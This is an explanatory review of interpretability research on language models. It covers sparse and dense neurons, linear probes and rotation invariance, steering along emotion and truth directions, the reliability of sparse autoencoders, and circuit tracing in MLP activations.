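Bricken and colleagues explain why neurons can become polysemantic using an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss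 is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models.

But the example depends on having too few neurons. With one neuron each for A, B and C, and D represented by none of them firing, the network could predict every word perfectly and would gain nothing by mixing features. So sparse activations might work better in a much wider layer.

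Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) tried this in a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream (four times is typical). After the ReLU, the MLP keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The researchers also trained ordinary dense models, which keep every activation.

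GPT-4o-mini scored 100 random neurons from each model. For each neuron, it described the text that activated the neuron most, then used that description to sort 20 new excerpts into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that didn't. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
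| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. The relative gap is larger when the scores are measured from chance, at 0.366 for the sparse model and 0.105 for the dense one. Greater width alone made neurons somewhat clearer, but sparsity accounted for most of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons at several levels of activation, and each had a recognisable meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

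These results call for caution because the test excerpts favoured strong activations, each model was trained only once, and children's stories contain simpler concepts than most text. But the dense models were given the same stories and test, so neither the simple text nor the choice of excerpts obviously accounts for the gap. The sparse model's main drawback is its size, since it needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss.

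Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the sparse layer's output fairly accurately, but its neurons were polysemantic. One of them combined four sparse neurons for unrelated things, including body parts and expressions of time. On average, the activity accompanying one dense neuron was spread over about 150 sparse ones. The dense layer still had a privileged basis, but it had too few neurons to represent the features separately.

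In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with sparse weights, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. According to Korznikov and colleagues, this produced compact circuits that a person can inspect. This finding is evidence about small groups of connected neurons, and a single neuron with few connections may still be active on many kinds of input.

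### What sparsity adds to a privileged basis

These experiments suggest that the sufficiency claim leaves out two conditions that make neurons easier to interpret, which are that few neurons are active at once and that there are enough of them that features don't have to share neurons. Neither condition seems to be enough by itself. The dense model with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667, and Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when only one could be active at a time. Even together, the two conditions don't guarantee that every neuron is interpretable, since a score of 0.866 leaves room for neurons with several meanings.

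Sparse activation also depends on the axes. Randomly rotating a vector with eight non-zero coordinates out of 8,192 makes almost every coordinate non-zero. Keeping only a layer's eight largest activations requires treating each coordinate separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis. The Sparse Transformer's success is therefore consistent with the claim that a privileged basis is necessary. Its neurons are easy to interpret because the architecture makes their axes matter on almost every input, whereas in an ordinary ReLU layer many neurons can be active together and jointly represent a feature.

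## Linear probes in layers without a privileged basis

No coordinate of the residual stream has a special role in the architecture, so researchers usually look for directions rather than individual coordinates. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's activations.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network and records the chosen layer's activation vector x for each one. The probe computes the score w·x + b, where w is a vector with one weight per unit and b is an offset. In logistic regression, a standard method, the predicted probability that the noun is plural is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the squared length of w to discourage large weights.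 The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of its training.

### Why a probe doesn't depend on the axes

Rotation preserves dot products and lengths. If a rotation R turns every activation vector x into Rx, a probe with weights Rw gives the same scores on the rotated activations as a probe with weights w gives on the originals, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. The two probes also have the same L2 penalty, since Rw and w have the same length. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, uses these two facts to prove that training on rotated activations yields the rotated probe, which makes the same predictions.

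A probe can therefore classify inputs accurately even when each single unit is almost useless for doing so. Suppose a layer has 1,024 units and two equally common classes of input. The class averages differ by 4 along a direction that has a weight of 1/32 on every unit, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe puts its threshold halfway between the averages, two standard deviations from each, and classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly. On any single unit, the averages differ by only 4/32 = 0.125, so the best threshold classifies only 52.5% correctly.

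If we rotate the layer so that this direction lies along the first axis, a classifier that uses only unit 1 is right 97.7% of the time, and the other 1,023 units carry no information about the class. The full probe has that same accuracy before and after the rotation, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the direction lines up with a unit.

### Directions that researchers have read and then changed

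The classic case is the gender direction in word embeddings, which researchers found by subtracting word vectors rather than by training a classifier. Elhage and colleagues recount that researchers also found a direction for singular and plural. Subtraction doesn't depend on the axes either, since Ra − Rb = R(a − b) for any rotation R. Turning "king" into "queen" was also a simple intervention, in which researchers changed the vector along one direction and checked the result.

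Recent studies use much the same method in the residual stream. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion directions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varied most. The dot product of an activation vector with the resulting vector indicates how strongly the emotion is present.

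To test whether these directions affect the model's choices, they asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with its reading for "blissful" and at −0.74 with its reading for "hostile". They then added one emotion's vector to the residual stream wherever the text named an activity in one half of the list. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, enough on the usual Elo scale that the model would pick an activity 77% of the time instead of 50%. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation between that emotion's readings and the ratings, which would be unlikely if adding vectors merely disrupted the model.

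Truth is another example. *MURANO* (2026) repeats an experiment that Marks and Tegmark ran on LLaMA-2, an older open model. The experiment uses a truth direction, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, measured in layer 14 at each statement's last token. The model normally favours the word TRUE over FALSE more strongly after true statements than after false ones. Adding the direction to the activations for false statements closed 88% of that gap, and subtracting it from those for true statements closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark reported 85% and 97%.

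These results refute the claim that nothing can be interpreted in a layer without a privileged basis. Adam may make the stored axes of the residual stream slightly special, but neither method relies on them. If a rotation R is applied to the stream, the directions rotate with it, and so does the effect of adding a direction d to an activation h, because Rh + Rd = R(h + d).

### Readable information that the network may not use

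The main objection to probes is that they may find information the network doesn't use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

A probe may even track something that only correlates with the label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. The probe may learn to recognise any person if the training data contrast politicians' names with random words, or anything political if the data contrast politicians with other people.

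One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a simple version in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose, and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The best probe was right 97% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

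Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to any features that correlate with them, so it can't rule out that the probe tracks one of those features instead. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side gave which instruction. It was right 80% of the time, so these surface features could account for most of the probe's accuracy, but not the remaining 17 percentage points.

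Even a probe that passes both checks may read information that the network does not use, and only an intervention can test for that. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read the birth years of 8,000 people from the residual stream of Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they took one person's activation vector and replaced its component along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade of birth should move to the second person's.

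| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on squared length | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe read the birth year best, but swapping with it had no effect on the model, whose error was 13.7 with or without the swap. The penalised probe read the year less well, but swapping with it roughly halved the error, almost as much as using a direction trained for the purpose. Testing the probes on new people would have revealed the unpenalised probe's weakness, since its reading error rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for the penalised probe. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, however, the unpenalised probe was more accurate even on new data, yet intervening with it still had almost no effect.

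Emneby and colleagues explain this by splitting the activations into uncorrelated components. The probe's weight on each component is c/(v + λ/n), where c is the component's covariance with the label, v is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a component with c = 0.5 and v = 4, but doesn't use another with c = 0.0001 and v = 0.0001, a covariance that could easily be sampling noise. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.125 and 1, so the unused component gets eight times the weight of the used one. The best penalty for Llama-2-7B had λ/n = 1.25, which would make the weights about 0.095 and 0.00008. The penalty works equally well in any basis.

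The same problem may have affected the instruction probes. The direction that best separated the outcomes came from a method that also boosts low-variance components, used with almost no penalty. Adding this direction to the stream raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer from 13% to only 16%. Adding the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53%.

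A direction can also be too general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that distinguish truth from falsehood across many subjects and others that do so in only one. When they intervened on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the narrow directions raised the odds of correct answers over wrong ones, by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe in Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises 77% of the time, but that removing the probe's direction restored none of 25 suppressed correct answers, while removing a different direction restored 11.

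Interventions can also mislead. A large push may change the output just by disturbing the model, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large push in an unrelated direction. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) reports such a comparison for a direction that encodes position in a scene. Pushing along it had about 82 times the effect of an equal push that the probe couldn't read, but this effect was on the probe's output rather than the model's answers. Emneby and colleagues add that unnatural activation values can trigger pathways the network never normally uses. Their swaps reduce this risk because each value comes from a real input.

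Given this objection, a probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses a direction. Some directions in such layers can still be interpreted, however, since the emotion and truth directions passed causal tests.

### Probes restricted to a few coordinates

None of this is evidence against the necessity claim, which concerns single coordinates. Testing that claim requires a probe whose accuracy depends on the basis, such as one that can use only a few coordinates. Such a probe can measure how closely a direction aligns with an axis. In the earlier example, a probe restricted to one unit is right 52.5% of the time in the original basis and 97.7% of the time after the rotation that aligns the direction with an axis.

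A milder restriction is to penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero. This sum depends on the axes. For example, it is 7 for the vector (3, 4), but 5 if the axes are rotated so that the same vector becomes (5, 0). The L1 penalty helps when few coordinates matter. In one of Ng's experiments, only one of up to 1,000 coordinates was relevant and the probe had 100 training examples. The error stayed very low with the L1 penalty but rose towards 50% with the squared penalty. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that methods unaffected by rotation remain at a disadvantage even with more examples than coordinates.

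Gurnee and colleagues restricted their probes to a fixed number of MLP neurons, sometimes only one, and tested over 100 features in seven language models. They chose MLP activations because these have a privileged basis. Apart from "optimization quirks", they saw no reason to expect a few coordinates of the residual stream to be enough for a probe. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. In early layers, many features required combinations of polysemantic neurons.

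Results from the residual stream are harder to interpret. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) probed BERT, an early transformer, for grammatical properties in 36 languages. On average, 35 of its 768 coordinates held a reasonable amount of the information. But a search for the best coordinates would find informative ones even if the properties weren't aligned with individual coordinates. If the direction in the earlier example pointed at random in 768 dimensions, the 35 coordinates with the largest weights would still classify about 85% of inputs correctly. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) also suggests that the information in BERT is spread out, since the subspace that holds it may involve many more coordinates than it has dimensions.

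*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents contrary evidence and describes the residual stream as aligned with its stored axes in practice. It reports that the signs of the raw coordinates detect concepts as well as a trained sparse autoencoder does, and that single coordinates detect few concepts in untrained models. If stored coordinates reliably outperform random directions, the weaker necessity claim would be false.

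However, combining units' signs can work without alignment. In the 1,024-unit example, each unit's sign is right only 52.5% of the time, but a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. After a typical random rotation, the vote would still be right about 90% of the time if the signs of units with negative weights were flipped. The comparison with untrained models doesn't establish alignment either, because training could create meaningful directions without aligning them with the axes.

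## Learned dictionaries in layers without a privileged basis

A linear probe can find a direction only for a property that someone has labelled. Dictionary learning, usually done with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), looks for directions without labels. Researchers often train SAEs on layers without a privileged basis, such as the residual stream, and then interpret the latents one at a time. If the latents are meaningful, they seem to contradict the idea that individual units are worth interpreting only in a privileged basis.

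### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In their version, latent i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is its encoder vector and bᵢ its bias. The reconstruction is

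x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the decoder vector, the direction that latent i adds, and c is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps few latents active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has coordinates, which lets it represent features in superposition.

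Suppose x is (3, 4) and the biases and offset are zero. One latent whose encoder and decoder vectors are both (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5 and rebuilds x exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. Two latents along the stored axes also rebuild x exactly, but their activations of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 7λ. If many activation vectors lie along (0.6, 0.8), a latent that points that way gives a lower penalty than two along the stored axes.

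### Rotating the layer under study

Suppose we rotate every activation vector x to Rx, and rotate the encoder vectors, decoder vectors and offset in the same way. Since (Reᵢ)·(Rx) = eᵢ·x, every latent keeps its activation. The reconstruction becomes Rx̂, and the error R(x − x̂) has the same length as before. Each Rdᵢ also has the same length as dᵢ, so neither term of the loss changes. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the layer's stored axes, and the best SAE for the rotated layer is the rotated copy of the best SAE for the original, with latents that respond to the same text.

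Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still depend on the axes in which activations are stored. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their SAEs with Adam, whose updates depend on those axes. If the initial weights and the activations were both rotated, training would therefore not produce an exact rotated copy of the original SAE.

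### The privileged basis inside the SAE

A sparse autoencoder's hidden layer has a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each latent separately and rotating the latents' axes would change the L1 penalty. Each latent is therefore a neuron in the strict sense, even when the layer it describes has no such neurons.

The SAE thus supplies a privileged basis that the layer itself lacks. This doesn't contradict the necessity claim, because that claim concerns the layer's own coordinates and a latent is not one of them. It also fits the looser claim that something must single out an axis before its unit is worth examining, since the penalty does so here. The emotion and truth directions had already refuted the stronger claim that nothing in a layer without a privileged basis can be interpreted, and meaningful latents would add to the evidence against it.

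A privileged basis is also not sufficient to make a learned dictionary's individual latents interpretable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a latent that responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers films and toys. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, people scored below 30% on one in seven latents, little better than guessing.

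A researcher can also discard the SAE and keep a latent's decoder vector, which is an ordinary direction in the layer's activation space. That direction may come from the network, the text the network processed, or the SAE's training, and whether it tells us about the network depends on which.

### Latents, stored coordinates and random directions

Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with the stored coordinates of the residual stream, mainly in Pythia-70M, a small language model with a 512-coordinate stream. Their SAEs used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, and had twice as many latents as the stream has coordinates. The researchers also tested random directions and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and ICA, with 150 directions of each kind.

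They scored each direction by the method of Bills and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote a description from five text fragments that activated the direction strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on five more such fragments and five random ones.

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. Their lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the last layer. Every method scored lower on random fragments alone, but the latents still scored highest. Many latents were still hard to describe. The first five in one early layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

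The stored coordinates scored no better than random directions. This result directly supports the weaker necessity claim and counts against the report in *The Signs Were Always There* that the stream is aligned with its stored axes in practice. It also makes it unlikely that the SAE succeeded because Adam drew its latents towards those axes. However, the evidence comes from small models. Cunningham and colleagues also set negative values to zero before scoring the stored coordinates and random directions, which left the negative side of each untested.

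For example, one latent responded almost only to apostrophes, whereas the stored coordinate that best represented apostrophes also responded moderately to many other tokens. Removing the latent's contribution from the stream mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, as one would expect, since "s" often follows an apostrophe.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to change which name the model gives in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". This took fewer edits along SAE directions in the residual stream than along PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, which suggests that sparsity helped to find directions the model uses. But the dictionaries also missed a good deal, since replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

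### Larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, which they chose partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to study. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

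One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The language model Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 passages that activated this latent matched that interpretation, and it rated the passages with the strongest activations as highly consistent. Passages with weaker activations included some about other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose this latent and three others because they were easy to interpret, so these results don't show what a typical latent is like.

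Since then, researchers have changed how SAEs enforce sparsity. TopK SAEs keep only the k most active latents for each input, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. None of these changes uses the layer's axes.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstruct activations almost as well as SAEs trained on 500 million, but that the latents need far more data to stabilize. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched latents from the 500-million-token run, compared with 29% from the 50-million-token run. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found particular directions.

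### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the same point on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation vector had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200. When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The data therefore determined the directions, and the BatchTopK SAE missed them because of how it learned.

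With a more realistic mixture of common and rare directions, each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in which one part stayed random. They froze the decoder vectors, froze the encoder vectors, or "soft-froze" the decoder vectors, letting them move only while their cosine with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A language model then used descriptions of BatchTopK latents to predict which texts activated them. Its accuracy was 88% for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the ordinary one.

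The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because its vectors can still move a long way towards features. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point. The SAE's encoder was also free to learn what activates each latent, which is what the descriptions are about.

Freezing the vectors completely is a better control, and it reduced performance more. Freezing the decoder of a JumpReLU SAE cut the share of variance explained from 85% to 58%, and freezing the encoder cut it to 60%. On RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one fact about a subject without changing others, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings, while the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62.

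Each latent in the frozen encoder read the stream along a random direction, yet about 30% had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate (guessing gives 50%). About 160 of the SAE's 73,728 latents were active at once, so an average latent was active on only 0.2% of tokens. A random direction can evidently seem meaningful when a language model is given only its most extreme inputs. This is the most worrying result, because it means that a high score for one latent is poor evidence that its direction is special.

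In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, five times on the same SAE. When a probe could use only one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues reported scores of 0.69 for a partly random SAE and 0.72 for an ordinary one on a test of this kind, a difference close to that threshold.

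Two other tests in the suite did worse. They measure whether removing certain latents corrects a biased classifier, or makes a classifier less accurate on one class but not others. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. The most reliable test used probes on 113 datasets, but even that test did not reliably distinguish variants of the same type of SAE.

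These failures weaken negative results as well as positive ones, since a test that can't rank two trained SAEs may also fail to distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another way to test an SAE is to randomise the network but still train the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix, including the token embeddings, with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing, which tests a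 latent's description on highlighted tokens.

In the larger models, latents from randomised networks run on real text scored about as well for ease of description as those from the trained networks. In a control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each occurrence of a token with a fresh random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

The SAE had the same architecture in every case, so the control also confirms that its privileged basis can't produce interpretable latents by itself. Much of their interpretability seems to come from the sparse structure of the text. Even a random embedding gives each token its own direction, and Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may largely preserve the structure of its input, or even add to it.

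Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In randomised models it was generally lower and didn't grow, so their latents mostly tracked one or a few tokens. Descriptions of such latents can be accurate, but they describe the text more than anything the network learned.

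### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE simply uncovered a network's directions, a second SAE with different initial weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such SAEs to maximize the overall similarity between paired vectors. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE.

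Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Smaller SAEs trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42%, and after nine runs about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had good descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable directions. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity overlapped more across runs than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

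The disagreement matters less if it mostly affects unimportant latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared across runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still reduced reconstruction quality much less.

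Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that SAEs often learn the same subspace but with different axes. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale, because the loss differs little between sets of directions within such a subspace. The subspaces were large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole stream's, so their overlap is less surprising.

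Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole set should still find the most common ones, provided it allows a suitable number of active latents. By analogy, if a small vocabulary had a single word for "tree beside a pavement", describing a tree alone would take a second word to remove the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be more efficient. The theorem would also explain why the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test found mainly common directions.

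They tested the theory on the vectors that two large models produce to represent whole texts. Directions from smaller SAEs often reappeared in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared many directions. For PCA, the overlap between collections was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similar variances and correlations in the texts don't explain the agreement between SAEs.

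| Comparison | Latents in each SAE | Share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | 30% |
| Different seeds, Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,000 | 42% |
| Different seeds, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Different training texts (Peng and colleagues) | 16,384 | 26–59% |
| Smaller SAE against all five larger ones (Peng and colleagues) | 4,096 against 8,192 to 131,072 | about 70% |

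The figures vary partly because researchers count matches differently. Every row uses a cosine threshold of about 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match as well, while the other figures use only decoder vectors. The models, layers and training lengths also differ. Although a substantial share of directions do not recur, even 26% is far more than chance would produce, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7.

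### Latents as inputs to a probe

If SAE latents match the concepts that people label, they should make probing easier, since a probe with an L1 penalty would need only a few of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

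To avoid choosing the winner with hindsight, the researchers picked the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its performance on new data. Under ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced, and with incorrect labels an SAE probe did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

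A good match between a latent and a concept can be misleading. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but didn't respond to the French translation at all, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than probes on raw activations. For the comparison, they summarized the raw activations for each text by taking the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this makes little sense without a privileged basis. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 1). If we first rotate the layer by 45 degrees, they give (0.71, 0.71), which is the rotated version of (1, 0), not of (1, 1). The summary therefore depends on arbitrary axes, while the same operation on SAE latents uses axes that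 the SAE has made special. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a summary that doesn't depend on the axes, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

These results are good evidence that SAEs add little when someone already has labels. They are weaker evidence that the latents' directions are not real, because a probe can learn the labelled direction directly. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

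### Network, data or method

The directions that SAEs find probably come from all three sources, in proportions that differ between latents. The method determines the number of directions and, where the data allow more than one choice, the axes within a region. Latents that appear in only one run depend most on the method.

Experiments on randomised networks show that much of the sparse structure comes from the data. Directions that recur between runs could still reflect the data, since a direction for a common token would presumably also recur in SAEs trained on an untrained network. The agreement that Peng and colleagues found between collections of text could too, because different collections share many words and ideas.

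Some directions do seem to come from the network rather than the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it. Nothing in the SAE's training data linked the pictures to the words, so the network must have represented both along a similar direction. The apostrophe latent's effect on the next token also shows that later computation uses that latent's direction. A good description is therefore not enough to attribute a direction to the network. The direction should also recur across training runs, do something that latents from a randomised copy of the network don't, and change the output as its description predicts.

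## Circuits traced through neurons and through learned features

The interpretability scores in earlier sections measure how well someone can predict when a unit is active, but they don't show how a network produces a particular output. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of units and the connections between them that together account for the output. A few of a layer's units should be enough if its axes line up with the steps of its computation. Otherwise, each step will involve many units and the circuit will be large. Circuit size is therefore another test of whether neurons are better to study than other units.

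### How to trace and test a circuit

Arora and colleagues traced circuits for subject–verb agreement. A language model should give "are" a higher score, or logit, than "is" after "The parents", and a lower one after "The parent". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits.

Each unit first gets an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to this difference. The score is the change in the unit's activation between the two sentences times the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.4. Because the gradient can vary between the two activations, a standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several points between them. The units with the highest scores form the circuit.

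The second step is to run the model with every other unit of the same kind held at its average activation, which is called mean ablation. If m is the average logit difference, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness matters because a network may have two groups of units that can each produce the behaviour. Either group alone would be faithful, but ablating it would change m little.

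### Small circuits in the MLP activations

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four agreement tasks. In some, a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each task they selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 40. Circuits in the MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits in the MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features had used MLP outputs, which made neurons look much worse than they were.

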